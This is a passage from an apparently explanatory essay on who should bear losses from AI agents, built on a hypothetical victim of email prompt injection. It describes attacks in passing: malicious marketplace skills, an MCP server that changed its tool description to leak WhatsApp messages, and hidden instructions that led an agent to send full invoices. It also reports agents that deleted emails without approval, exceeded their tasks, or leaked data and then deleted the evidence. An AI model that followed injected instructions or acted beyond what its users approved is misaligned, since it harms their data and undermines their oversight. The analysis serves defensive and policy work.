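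The analogy to a firm of human assistants would not be enough for Ana to collect that much in California, because such a firm can also limit its liability by contract and invoke the economic loss rule against a client's purely financial losses. Californian lawmakers or judges would have to remove both protections for agents. Otherwise, a court could agree that the deployer was responsible for everything its agent did, and Ana would still recover only about 120 dollars. In Europe, the duties of data controllers already come close to allowing the larger recovery for the tax file.

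## The case for holding suppliers of tools and marketplaces responsible

Someone Ana has never met wrote her invoice skill, and a marketplace offered it to her. The companies that trained her model and sold her the agent did not write it. The argument for holding suppliers of tools and marketplaces responsible is that a small add-on can do as much damage as the agent itself, and that one flaw in a shared component can reach the users of hundreds of products. Holding suppliers responsible is difficult because many are volunteers and a few are criminals using false names.

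### What an added component can reach

A skill like Ana's consists mainly of written instructions, sometimes with program files. Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes the skills on OpenClaw's marketplace, ClawHub, as Markdown packages with broad access to the user's system. Markdown is plain text with simple formatting marks. A connector links an agent to an outside service such as a calendar or customer database. Connectors commonly use MCP, which Anthropic's *What is Model Context Protocol?* compares to USB-C, the plug that fits many devices.

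Under MCP, the harness connects to a "server", a program that offers one or more tools and supplies the tool descriptions that the model reads. *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), guidance from the US National Security Agency, gives the example of an assistant that plans a trip abroad with separate tools for airports, visa rules and flights. Some servers run elsewhere on the internet, while others run on the user's own computer and have to be started by the harness.

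A local server usually runs under the same user account as the harness, so it can often open whatever the agent can open. According to the Model Context Protocol project's security policy, the link between the two programs "is not a sandbox", and whoever deploys them is responsible for isolating them. A skill's instructions, by contrast, join the text the model reads, and the agent carries them out with the tools and permissions it already has. Even a skill that contains no program can therefore get the agent to open a file and send it elsewhere.

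One component can also exploit another's access. The NSA describes an experiment in which researchers connected an agent to both a trusted WhatsApp server and a malicious server. The malicious server's tool description caused the agent to expose the user's WhatsApp messages. That server had shown a harmless description at installation and switched to the harmful one after its second use, so a user who read the description carefully before approving the server would have found nothing wrong.

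Socket quotes the security researcher Jamieson O'Reilly as saying that people treat installing a skill like installing Spotify, when it is closer to giving someone full control of their machine.

### The dispute over MCP

OX Security's *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers*, published in April 2026, is about the official MCP software kits, the ready-made code that developers build on. To start a local server, a kit reads a command from the product's settings and runs it without first checking that the command will start an MCP server. If the command does something else, the kit reports an error only after the command has run.

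This is harmless as long as the product's own developer writes the settings. But some products let people enter settings through a web page, and some coding agents can edit the settings file, so a stranger or a prompt injection may be able to choose the command.

OX ran commands on six live services and made more than 30 reports to affected projects, which led to at least ten entries in the public register of software flaws. The 150 million in the title counts downloads, which may include many downloads of the same kit by one developer. OX found about 7,000 vulnerable servers that anyone could reach over the internet, and its figure of 200,000 is an upper estimate.

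OX had written to Anthropic in January. VentureBeat's *200,000 MCP servers expose a command execution flaw* attributes only one word of the response to Anthropic itself, which called the behaviour "expected". The article relies on OX for the claims that Anthropic declined to change the protocol and considered it the developers' job to check inputs. ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector for supply chain* quotes a longer reply to OX, in which Anthropic denied that this was a valid vulnerability "as it requires explicit user permission for the file change". A critical blog post, flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*, quotes another reply calling the design "a secure default". When VentureBeat published its article in May, Anthropic had made no separate public statement and had not answered the outlet's questions.

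The reply about permission suits coding agents, most of which ask before changing the settings file. Even with these agents, OX found that users could approve a change without knowing what it would do, and one product, Windsurf, didn't ask at all. The reply makes little sense for a web page where a stranger types in the command, because the machine's owner never approves it.

After OX's first report, the MCP project added a recommendation to use such local connections with caution. ITPro reports that the revised policy makes developers responsible for securing their own code. OX's researchers answered that "developers are not security engineers" and that nobody can expect tens of thousands of them to find and fix the same flaw separately. The researchers' best evidence comes from Flowise, a tool for building agents. Its developers had seen the danger and allowed only certain commands, but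 OX got around the restriction in one step.

OX wanted one repair at the source, which every product built on the kits would then inherit. It proposed four changes:

1. The kits would start only programs listed in a fixed file, called a manifest, instead of accepting any command.
2. They would block high-risk programs by default.
3. Developers who let a command vary would have to switch on an explicit "dangerous mode".
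4. Marketplaces would require a signed security manifest from a developer whose identity they had verified.

Anthropic declined all four, according to flyingpenguin, whose author promotes his own security tool. OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* describes a more modest request to Anthropic for either a preset list of commands or just the dangerous-mode setting.

In *If "stdio" is a Vulnerability, So Is "git clone"*, Hirschberg (2026) accepts OX's findings but objects to singling out MCP. Developer tools such as Git, npm and Jupyter have run commands from files for years. MCP products usually ask the user to approve each server, which puts them about midway in Hirschberg's ranking of such safeguards. Some common tools run a command as soon as someone opens a folder. Hirschberg argues that a connector is no riskier than any other software package, and that users should install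 only those they trust. Both OX and Hirschberg, who co-founded a security company, have products to sell.

The comparison is fair to Anthropic but not very reassuring. Hirschberg's examples include a worm that used the same kind of setting to spread through more than 795 npm packages in late 2025. He also concedes that the older tools assume a person will read a file before the computer acts on it. An agent can write such a file after reading a malicious web page. He would strengthen the approval step in all these tools, for example by requiring new approval whenever the file changes.

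OX's proposal for a dangerous-mode setting is better than its proposal to block risky programs. OX defeated that kind of blocking at Flowise, since a permitted program may be able to start others. The dangerous-mode setting would alert developers who had never noticed the problem, though it wouldn't stop anyone determined to ignore it. Products that need the feature would have to add one line of code, a burden so small that refusing the precaution would be hard to justify under Hand's test.

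Anthropic might not be the only one that owed that duty. It gave MCP to a non-profit foundation in December 2025, a month before OX contacted the company. A court that wanted to hold the supplier of the kits responsible would have to choose between Anthropic, which designed them, and the foundation, which had just received them.

### Malicious skills on ClawHub

An MCP kit can be dangerous even when its developers mean well, but some of the skills on ClawHub were malicious from the start. The security company Koi reviewed all 2,857 skills listed there around 1 February 2026 and classed 341 (12%) as malicious, according to VPN Central's *OpenClaw adds VirusTotal scanning to block malicious ClawHub skills*. A typical malicious skill looked like a useful tool but came with instructions to download a file or run a script before using it.

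Koi linked 335 of the 341 to a single campaign, without which the share would have been 0.2%. The 12% therefore reflects how easily one group could flood the marketplace more than how many authors were dishonest.

Other counts measured different things. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover Over 200 Malicious Skills on OpenClaw Distributing Password-Stealing Malware* (2026) covers both ClawHub and the code-hosting site GitHub, so its figure probably overlaps with Koi's. VirusTotal (2026), a malware-scanning service owned by Google, counts "hundreds" of problem skills, some carelessly written and others deliberately malicious. It links 314 skills to one account that repeatedly published malware. An audit by the security company Snyk, which the marketing blog Digital Applied summarises, looked for skills that exposed passwords or access keys, which is a serious flaw but not evidence of bad intent.

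| Count | What it covered | What it found | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koi | All 2,857 skills on ClawHub | 341 malicious | 12% |
| ThaiCERT | ClawHub and GitHub, 27 January to 1 February | More than 230 harmful | No total given |
| VirusTotal | More than 3,016 skills | "Hundreds", careless or malicious | No exact figure |
| Snyk | 3,984 skills | 283 exposing credentials | 7.1% |
| Unit 42 | ClawHub, February to May | 5 malicious and not blocked | No total given |

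None of these figures shows how many people installed a malicious skill or what they lost.

ClawHub responded quickly. On 7 February, OpenClaw announced that VirusTotal would scan every skill. According to The Hacker News' *Malicious ClawHub Skills* (2026), ClawHub checks each skill's digital fingerprint against VirusTotal's records. If there is no match, it sends the skill to VirusTotal for automated code analysis. ClawHub then approves skills that appear harmless, attaches a warning to suspicious ones and blocks downloads of malicious ones. It rescans skills daily in case they change. OpenClaw also made O'Reilly its security lead and set up a formal way to report flaws.

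The five skills that Unit 42 found came after these changes. OpenClaw banned the accounts that Unit 42 reported. The two studies used different counting methods, so the difference between 341 and five doesn't measure how much safer ClawHub became.

### What to require of a marketplace

A marketplace can check a skill once for everyone who might install it. Suppose it lists 3,000 skills and a competent review takes an hour. Reviewing them all would take 3,000 hours. If 100,000 users each installed five skills and spent ten minutes checking each one, they would spend more than 83,000 hours in total, and most of them wouldn't know what to look for.

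Updates make reviewing more expensive. If every author updates a skill monthly and each update needs another hour of review, the marketplace pays for 36,000 hours a year. At 50 euros an hour, that is 1.8 million euros, or 18 euros per user. This is nearly the price of the sandbox in the earlier example. A marketplace that charges nothing can't add it to the price, so it would be hard to call a marketplace careless for not having an expert read every update.

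ClawHub announced automated scanning within a week of Koi's audit, so a marketplace that still does no scanning has little excuse. According to OX Security's *The MCP Supply Chain Risk*, nine of 11 MCP marketplaces accepted a malicious test server without review, while GitHub's managed registry blocked it. OX made only one submission to each, but the result shows that at least one marketplace had a check that worked. Marketplaces are also better placed than anyone else to remove a component once someone reports it and to notify the people who installed it.

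American law doesn't clearly require any of this. In *Bolger v. Amazon* (2020), a California appeals court held Amazon strictly liable for an exploding laptop battery that another company had sold through its site. Amazon had stored the battery, taken the payment and shipped it. The Texas Supreme Court reached the opposite result in *Amazon v. McMillan* (2021), because Amazon had never owned the product. A free registry does much less than Amazon did in either case. It could also invoke section 230, a federal law that generally protects websites from liability as publishers of other people's content, and a skill made of text would probably count as content.

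In the EU, the Digital Services Act generally protects a hosting service from liability for illegal material until it knows about the material, after which it must act quickly. The Act also bars governments from imposing a general duty to monitor what a service hosts. A rule that marketplaces must scan every skill would probably need new legislation, while a duty to remove reported malware fits the existing law fairly well.

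Scanning also has limits that no legal duty can remove. Virus scanners are good at recognising harmful code, but a skill can do harm through instructions in ordinary English. An instruction to send each invoice to an outside address "for tax checks" could be part of a real service or a theft, and no one can tell which from the wording alone. Attackers can also host the harmful part on another site. OpenSourceMalware's *Malicious ClawHub skills use external websites to hide in plain sight* describes a campaign that used this method and concludes that ClawHub could do little about material it didn't host. In either case, the marketplace would have a reasonable defence if it had scanned properly.

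A more promising check would compare what a skill is for with the access it requests. *The 'by design' security flaw of Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (bdtechtalks) recommends that marketplaces require a manifest listing the files and network addresses a component needs. If an invoice tool asks for every folder, a simple program can flag the mismatch without understanding the skill's instructions. But the manifest helps only if the harness also enforces it, because otherwise a dishonest author can declare one folder and use them all.

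### Volunteers and false names

Many authors give their work away under licences that disclaim all responsibility, and some then lose interest. The NSA notes that many popular MCP servers no longer have active maintainers, and OX waited weeks for replies from some projects. Making volunteers pay for every loss would give them a good reason to stop publishing. Similarly, in the 1990s, suppliers of raw materials stopped selling to makers of medical implants because of the cost of lawsuits. Congress passed a law in 1998 to protect the suppliers.

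That objection is strongest for a hobbyist who made an honest mistake in a free tool. It doesn't apply to someone who deliberately publishes malware, or to a company that sells a carelessly built connector. Hobbyists could be liable only for deliberate or reckless harm, and a company that builds a free tool into a paid product could be responsible for checking it, much as EU law already provides.

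Dishonest authors are difficult to sue because nobody knows who they are. The account behind the 314 skills VirusTotal reported was called "hightower6eu". Even if a victim found its owner, the owner might have no money. Marketplaces could verify publishers' identities, as OX proposed, which would make it harder for one person to open new accounts after a ban. Verification would not have stopped the altered release of Cline, which someone published with a stolen credential. It could also drive away honest authors who have good reasons to stay anonymous.

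These problems strengthen the case for suing the marketplace, which can at least be identified and located. But ClawHub belongs to an open-source project too. A duty designed for Amazon could force a small registry to close and leave users to copy skills from forums, where nobody scans them. It makes more sense to increase the duty with a marketplace's size and revenue, and to require every marketplace at least to scan skills and quickly remove malicious ones.

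### The component parts doctrine

American law already has a rule for suppliers whose parts go into someone else's product. Under the component parts doctrine, as stated in the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, a commercial supplier is liable if its part was defective and caused the harm. If the part was sound, the supplier is liable only if it substantially participated in integrating the part into the product, and that integration made the product defective and caused the harm.

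The patients in *In re TMJ Implants* (1996) had been injured by jaw implants containing DuPont's Teflon. They sued DuPont because the implant maker had gone bankrupt. A federal appeals court ruled for DuPont because Teflon had many safe uses and DuPont had not designed the implants. This rule spares suppliers from becoming experts in every product their customers make. It assumes that the customer chose the part, knew what it was for and could test the result.

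The same reasoning applies to the developer of a simple connector. The NSA gives the example of a weather tool that someone later reuses to process sensitive data about people at a location. If the tool worked properly as a weather tool, its developer should not be held responsible for the later use.

The doctrine is harder to apply when an agent chooses its own tools. Suppose Ana asks her agent to convert an invoice into Swedish kronor. The agent searches a registry, finds a currency tool, connects to it and sends it the invoice. The tool's author doesn't know about Ana's agent, the agent's deployer doesn't know about the tool, and Ana may not know that the agent used one. The doctrine depends on someone having designed or tested that combination, but nobody did. The tool may also change after the agent first connects. The NSA points out that a server can often gain new abilities without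 asking the user to approve it again.

A court could treat the deployer as the integrator because the deployer let the agent pick tools and decided which registries it could pick from. The currency tool's author would still be liable for defects in the tool itself, and the deployer would have a reason to limit the agent to registries that check what they list. The author might bear a larger share of the liability if the tool's description was written to make agents choose it for jobs it couldn't do safely. An agent selects a tool largely by reading its description, so an author who writes a misleading one takes part in the integration. No court appears to have considered either argument.

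### What the suppliers would owe Ana

The attack on Ana came through her email, so her skill did not start it. The agent could already reach her mailbox, which held her tax file. The skill's author and the marketplace therefore owe her nothing for the identity fraud, however careless they were.

Whether Ana could claim for the deleted folder depends on what the agent could do before she installed the skill. If it could already delete files, the skill's excessive request made no difference, and she could claim nothing under this view. If it could only read her files, the skill's request added the power to delete them. An invoice tool doesn't need that power, and a marketplace that compared the skill's purpose with its permissions would have noticed. The skill's author and the marketplace would then share responsibility for the 5,000 euros of photos and client records, and Ana could claim 3,500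 euros after the usual 30% reduction for her own fault.

Ana would probably have to collect from the marketplace, because a hobbyist may be hard to find or unable to pay. The marketplace could seek a contribution from the deployer, whose harness granted the request and had no sandbox. The marketplace would have a better defence against Ana if it had told her plainly that an invoice tool requested permission to delete her files, and she had installed the tool anyway.

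## The case for leaving the risk with the user

If a plain warning can help a marketplace's defence, the companies that provide the model and the agent could argue that their own warnings should help their defence too. On this view, someone who knows what an agent can do and uses it to save time should bear any resulting losses, much as a skier accepts responsibility for injuries from a fall.

### Choice, knowledge and care

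The access that makes an agent dangerous also makes it useful. Scientific American's *OpenClaw* reports that early users called OpenClaw "AI with hands" because it worked directly on their files. Someone willing to accept a small chance of losing a folder to save an hour every day is worse off if the law takes away that choice. Free tools might disappear first. Security Boulevard's *The ‘Absolute Nightmare’ in Your DMs* (2026) reports that OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, has already admitted that he can't maintain the project alone.

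Users also know what their files are worth, while a deployer can't easily tell Ana's photos from a folder of duplicates. Contract law has long given people a reason to share that kind of knowledge. In *Hadley v. Baxendale* (1854), a carrier was late delivering a mill's broken crankshaft to the engineers who would copy it, and the mill stood idle. The English court did not hold the carrier liable for the lost profits because, in the judges' view, it had no reason to know that the mill would stop without the shaft. By the same reasoning, a novelist who gives an agent access to the only copy of a manuscript should warn the deployer or bear the loss. But the rule covers only unusual losses, and it is normal for a designer to have photos and client records on her computer.

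Compensation can also make people careless. Suppose a backup costs Ana 36 euros a year, and her agent has a 1% chance per year of deleting her 5,000-euro folder. The expected loss is 50 euros, so the backup is worth buying. If the deployer must repay the full 5,000, Ana saves 36 euros by going without a backup, while the deployer expects to lose 50 and raises its prices for everyone. Leaving her with a small part of the loss, as payment-card rules do, wouldn't change her mind, because the backup saves her money only if she would bear more than 3,600 euros of the loss. A backup also protects her against theft and broken disks, so a smaller share might be enough. The law could get the same result more directly by refusing compensation for anything an ordinary backup would have restored.

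That argument is convincing for the folder but much less so for the tax file, because it is harder for Ana to take the precautions that would have kept the file from a stranger.

### Accepting a risk in law

Lawyers call this defence "assumption of risk". Its best-known statement comes from *Murphy v. Steeplechase Amusement* (1929), in which a young man broke his kneecap on a Coney Island ride called the Flopper, a moving belt that threw people off their feet. He had watched others fall before he got on. Judge Benjamin Cardozo rejected his claim, writing that "the timorous may stay at home".

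The defence depends on what the person knew. According to the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, people do not assume a risk unless they know it exists and appreciate how serious it is. A disclaimer in the terms of service, by contrast, can bind someone who never read it. Consent is also limited in scope. In *Mohr v. Williams* (1905), a patient agreed to surgery on her right ear, but the surgeon operated on her left. The Minnesota Supreme Court held that her consent did not cover the operation on her left ear.

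California has narrowed the defence further. Since *Knight v. Jewett* (1992), a case about a touch football game, a defendant has no duty to remove the risks inherent in some activities, mostly sports and recreation, but must not increase them. Where the defendant does have a duty of care, the victim's decision to face the danger only reduces the damages. If a court extended the football rule to agents, it might treat occasional misread requests as an inherent risk, since no agent understands its user perfectly. Leaving out a sandbox would be harder to defend, because agents work well with one.

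### What OpenClaw tells its users

In early 2026, a leading OpenClaw maintainer known as Shadow gave the public a blunter warning than most companies would. Shadow wrote on the project's Discord forum that OpenClaw was "far too dangerous" for anyone who can't understand how to run a command line, as IBTimes UK's *AI Agents Are Autonomously Building Their Own Social Network* reports. Shadow added that the general public should not use the tool for now, according to ARY News' *OpenClaw creates a social network for AI agents*.

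This is much more useful than "actions may contain errors", because a designer like Ana would know from it to stay away. But it requires the wrong knowledge, since Ana could learn to type commands in an afternoon and still not know that a stranger can give her agent orders by email.

The project's documentation recommends much more. OpenClaw's *Security* assumes that each installation has one trusted operator, so people who don't trust one another should run separate installations with separate credentials, ideally on separate machines or at least under separate system accounts. It also provides a command for auditing the installation and instructions for containing a suspected break-in, replacing credentials and collecting evidence. It advises users to start with the smallest access that works, and says that no setup is perfectly secure. Someone who does all this has accepted the risk about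 as knowingly as anyone can, but has also had to do a system administrator's job. Fortune (2026) credits OpenClaw with trying to keep its users alert, but doubts that most average users can fully understand the problems.

Installing OpenClaw used to require a command line, which kept some people from using it. Tencent Cloud, DigitalOcean and Alibaba Cloud have since launched one-click installation, Security Boulevard reports, while experts still advise running OpenClaw only in isolation and with throwaway credentials. Ana wants an assistant to read her real mailbox, which it can't do if it is set up that way. A cloud company that sells easy access to a tool can't fairly rely on a warning its customers may never have seen.

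### Do users read what they approve?

The view would be stronger if users could stop a harmful action when the agent asks for permission. People who doubt this often cite Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which reports that users of the coding agent accept 93% of its permission prompts. The article also describes "approval fatigue", in which people gradually stop paying close attention. The claim that they approve without reading appears in *Anthropic's Shared Responsibility Security Model for AI Agents, Explained* (Pik, 2026), a post by an executive at a company that sells tools for monitoring agents, but not in Anthropic's article.

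Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) raised the reported approval rate to 97% and suggested that many users click reflexively. The approval rate alone can't show this, because a perfectly attentive user would also approve 97% of commands if 97% were harmless.

Anthropic therefore also paid a research vendor to run a better test. The vendor gave 1,053 testers a coding job and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers worked in a test environment without their own files at risk, so they may have been less careful than they would be on their own computers. Anthropic also had a product to promote, an automatic checker that blocked 89% of the same commands. But the test environment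 was the same throughout each session, so it doesn't easily explain why the refusal rate fell.

Experienced people describe the same habit. The engineer Sophie Alpert admits in *I don’t want AI agents controlling my laptop* (2025) that she usually approves commands when asked. In interviews and a survey for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners said they click through familiar prompts when tired or short of time. They also said that agents sometimes do more than the task requires without exceeding their permissions, so no prompt would have warned them.

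Some prompts do little to help even someone who reads them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents harming files and found that user review was a factor in 105. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows whatever that script contains. These reports come from people who had trouble, so they don't show how often prompts work.

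### What people notice when they supervise

Better prompts help users judge an agent's requests. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), 80 volunteers made 960 decisions about an agent's requests, half of which broke limits the user had set. In one scenario, the user wants an auditor to receive summary totals only. Hidden instructions make the agent copy the full invoices into a file, then ask to send it to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are permitted, so the request looks fine unless the reviewer knows what is in the file. Each volunteer used one of four kinds of prompt.

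| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The action, the user's limits and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

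The study is too small to distinguish between the last two rows, but the gap between the first and the last is large. The deployer chooses which of these prompts users see, so it is partly responsible when a user fails to notice an unsafe request. Even with the best prompt, users let through almost a quarter of the unsafe requests, and they took twice as long as with the simplest one. A user would spend about 55 minutes reading to answer 100 of the best prompts.

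Those volunteers knew that their job was to review requests, but the 303 people tested in *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) thought they were there to get some work done with an agent. The researchers had compromised the agents in nine scenarios, and each participant worked through three of them. In one, a mail agent leaked personal information in an automatic reply and then deleted the evidence, which is close to what happened to Ana. When participants had seen only a disclaimer at the start, 8.6% noticed something unusual. A constant reminder raised this to 20%, and an alert that interrupted their work raised it to 25%. Only 24% had noticed the disclaimer. Before the tasks, about three-quarters of participants had felt confident that they could spot problems with AI.

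People do better when the request is easy to understand. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) simulated a day with an AI assistant for 113 people from outside the software industry. The assistant took 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who decided on each action individually, from plain descriptions, blocked 59.6% of those seven. About a third allowed the assistant to read their bank transactions, and 88% let it phone the airport to confirm a flight. Some of those approvals were probably sensible choices by people who wanted the action taken, which is a point in favour of letting users decide.

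Yan also asked some participants to set standing rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules and "allow" for ten. They then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about, so they were less well protected than the participants who made separate decisions. Still, participants rarely chose blanket permission when asked calmly beforehand, so Ana's "always allow" may have expressed impatience with the prompts more than acceptance of the danger.

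Programming skill helps users catch an agent's errors, but even skilled users miss many. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people who knew Python an agent whose code sometimes contained a hidden defect that passed the supplied checks. Participants fixed 28 of 71 such defects, and when they missed one they were usually confident in the code. Advanced programmers fixed 57% and beginners 17%, but experience with agents made no measurable difference. Participants caught half the hidden defects that appeared in the task right after an obvious failure, but only one of 11 when the agent had done a task correctly in between. These were coding errors and not attacks on the user, but someone whose mail assistant has worked well for months has had much longer to relax and may be even less likely to notice a problem.

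Supervision has some value. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people did eight web tasks alone and watched OpenAI's Operator agent do eight others, all on pages designed to manipulate them. According to Hossain and colleagues' summary of this research, overseeing the agent helped people avoid the manipulation, but it also narrowed their attention and took more mental effort. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) cites several systems in which people and agents together outperformed agents alone. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that much of the evidence on oversight comes from artificial tasks. A person guarding their own tax records might do better than a paid tester, but no study here shows ordinary users reliably stopping attacks like the one on Ana.

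The studies undermine the claim that users are the cheapest cost avoiders because they can watch what the agent does. They do not disprove the separate claim that users consent to the risk, because people can accept a risk they cannot prevent, as a climber does with avalanches.

### Approving a plan

Deployers have responded to approval fatigue by asking users for approval less often. In Claude Code's Plan Mode, the agent describes everything it intends to do before acting. The user can edit and approve the plan, and can still interrupt the agent later. According to Anthropic's August figures, users reject 39% of plans, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. They evidently give plans more thought, although they may be rejecting designs they dislike rather than actions they consider dangerous.

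For *Waypoint*, Felder, Cena and Chen (2026) interviewed ten software practitioners about how they review coding agents' plans. Six skimmed the plans, limited their reading time or skipped the review, and five had accepted plans they didn't fully understand. One said that repeated confirmations had taught them to press "Enter, Enter, Enter, yes, yes, yes". The researchers also cite a large study in which coding agents often departed from their plans. They built a tool with structured, editable plans, and the 16 developers who tried it felt more in control but took longer to review plans.

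Reviewing a plan would have done little to protect Ana. It would have listed steps such as "read new mail, draft invoices, file attachments", and she would have been right to approve them. The agent found the hidden instructions only after it had started to carry out the plan. The harness would have had to block any action outside the approved plan, and making it do so is the deployer's job.

### Letting software approve

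Automatic approval goes further by replacing most of the user's decisions. In Claude Code's auto mode, a second model checks risky actions before they run. It receives the user's messages and the proposed commands. It does not receive the agent's explanations, which might bias it toward approval, or the content the agent has read, which might contain an attack. If it blocks an action, the agent tries another approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the user has to decide.

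Auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans in August 2026, and in October Anthropic announced the same change for most of its Claude apps. An early version of its checker missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checker had detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had approved. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) hasn't agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history, just as the patient in *Mohr* hadn't agreed to the operation the surgeon performed.

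In a later test that Anthropic commissioned, none of 720 prompt injection attempts succeeded against its newest models in auto mode. The checker can't be the main reason, because attacks on the newest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average even with permission checks switched off.

Automatic approval changes the argument about responsibility because the deployer makes the decision through its own software and the user sees nothing. If Ana had clicked "yes" to a deletion herself, the deployer could at least say that she saw the request. Anthropic now argues that its checker is safer than a typical user clicking through prompts, which is hard to reconcile with contract terms that make the user responsible for every action. The user still decides which accounts and folders to connect, whether to leave the default on, and when the stakes are too high to rely on it. Anthropic still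 recommends personal review for high-stakes changes to live systems, and its engineers concede that auto mode may be worse for someone who does check every command.

### The expert and the ordinary customer

Claude Code has a setting called "dangerously-skip-permissions", which turns off every permission prompt. An engineer who knows about prompt injection and could have used a sandbox, but deliberately chooses a setting with that warning in its name, has accepted the risk to their own files. If the deployer had to compensate that engineer, cautious customers would be paying for a risk they didn't take.

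Even this consent covers only what the agent might do when left to act freely, not a danger the engineer had no reason to suspect. Developers who installed the altered release of Cline knew a great deal about software, but none of them had agreed to a stranger's tampering. The choice may also be less free than it looks. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with the prompts bypassed, and probably not everyone who does this has weighed the danger. Some will have known of only two options, hundreds of interruptions or none.

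Expertise also doesn't guarantee control. Summer Yue, the Meta researcher whose agent deleted emails without waiting for her approval as instructed, had first tested the instruction on a small inbox, where it worked well. Her real inbox was so large that the software running the agent had to shorten the conversation and lost the instruction, as she explains in a post that Willison (2026) quotes. She had done what a careful user should do, and knowing that agents make mistakes hardly means that she had accepted this one.

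An ordinary customer who keeps the default settings has chosen much less. The deployer picked the defaults, and the customer may not know that a safer setting exists. Even knowing what the agent can reach is hard. Alpert notes that a laptop offers no good way to give an agent access to everything except the bank, the password manager and a few secret files. A court should therefore ask what the person knew and what they deliberately changed. Their job title is a poor guide to what they knew, since the technical professionals in Li's study noticed no more attacks than anyone else.

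### What Ana would bear

On the strictest version of this view, Ana bears all 10,000 euros, because she chose to connect her mailbox and to click "always allow".

She couldn't learn from the terms or the button that a stranger's email could direct her agent, so she didn't give informed consent to the risk to her tax file. One or more of the companies should bear the 5,000 euros of fraud losses.

The folder is different because Ana didn't need to understand agents to know that files can disappear, and she could have protected hers with a cheap backup. Under this view, she can fairly bear that 5,000-euro loss, including the part that other approaches would have repaid. She could fairly bear the whole 10,000 only if the deployer had explained the danger beside the button and offered a sandboxed setting that still handled her mail, and she had chosen "always allow" anyway.

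## The case for dividing responsibility, and the problem of tracing fault

Ana, her deployer, the model developer and the marketplace could each have prevented some of her loss, so the obvious compromise is to divide the loss among them. But shares that look fair can leave a company with too little at stake to take precautions, and a court can't set shares sensibly unless someone can show what each party's system did.

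### From the cloud to agents

The software industry already has a way of dividing security work, developed when companies began renting computers over the internet. The *Shared Responsibility Model* of AWS, Amazon's cloud business, makes Amazon responsible for security "of" the cloud and the customer responsible for security "in" the cloud. Amazon protects the buildings, the hardware and the software that divides one machine among many customers. A customer who rents a virtual computer has to update its operating system and configure its firewall. A customer who rents only storage leaves those jobs to Amazon but still decides who can open the files.

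The *AI Shared Responsibility Framework* (2026), from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), extends this to AI and tries to name exactly one accountable party for each component. Its example is a customer-service chatbot that leaks personal information after a prompt injection. The model developer is responsible for how easily the model follows injected instructions and for documenting that weakness. The cloud platform is responsible for keeping different customers' systems separate. The firm that built the chatbot is responsible for the filters and access limits that should have protected the records. The organisation using the chatbot is responsible for deciding which data it could access and for responding to the leak.

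CoSAI also shifts accountability as agents become more independent. A person who starts every action is mainly accountable for the results. When the agent carries out approved plans, or works within guardrails under supervision, accountability passes to the company that built the application. When people step in only for exceptions, the supplier of the agent platform shares it. On this scale, Ana's click on "always allow" moved accountability towards her deployer, while under Anysphere's terms a user who makes a similar choice accepts every risk. The top of the scale also breaks CoSAI's own rule that there must be exactly one accountable party, because two companies share accountability there.

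Anthropic similarly writes that security against prompt injection depends on "choices made by every party involved". A well-trained model can still fail if the harness is badly configured, a tool has too much access or the environment is exposed. Anthropic adds that shared standards don't replace the work developers have to do.

### Passing the work downstream

A vendor that writes the list of shared tasks can assign the difficult ones to the customer. SoftwareOne (2026), a software reseller, describes how Microsoft divides the work for Agent 365, its platform for managing companies' agents. Microsoft supplies the monitoring, the audit records and the means to enforce rules. The customer configures them, decides what the agents may do and is responsible for the outcomes. SoftwareOne finds this division reasonable but warns customers not to treat it as settled.

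Microsoft accepts operational responsibility for the full Copilot application, including plugins and safety systems, but its consumer terms make users "solely responsible" for what the agent does. These statements may apply to different customers, but they would be consistent even if they applied to the same ones, because running a system and paying for its failures are separate duties.

The Cloud Security Alliance's *Agent Shared Security and Safety Responsibility Model (Agent 3SRM)* (2026) gives every agent an "Agent Owner" with "ultimate, non-delegable accountability" for its actions. A bank with a security department could take on that role. If the Agent Owner of a consumer product is its subscriber, Ana would be accountable for a system she can't inspect.

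Vendors can also avoid work by refusing to share responsibility. Security Boulevard's *We Need a Shared Responsibility Model for AI* (2026), written by someone at a security company, reports that the company's researchers found flaws in several AI tools that let outsiders steal data or tamper with an assistant's memory. Vendors almost always replied that their security programmes covered only the model. The author wants shared responsibility because it would give vendors more to do.

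Complaints that providers pass security work to their customers predate AI agents. Eric Goldstein, then a senior official at the US cybersecurity agency CISA, accused technology providers of "systematic cost transference" to their customers, SC Media reports. Google Cloud concedes that the shared model requires customers to understand every service they use in depth. Fierce Network's *Google Cloud* quotes the company's alternative, "shared fate", in which the provider uses its own expertise to help customers stay secure. Google sells that help, but the problem it describes applies even more to Ana than to most cloud customers. A fair list of her responsibilities would include only tasks she knows about and can perform, such as keeping a backup.

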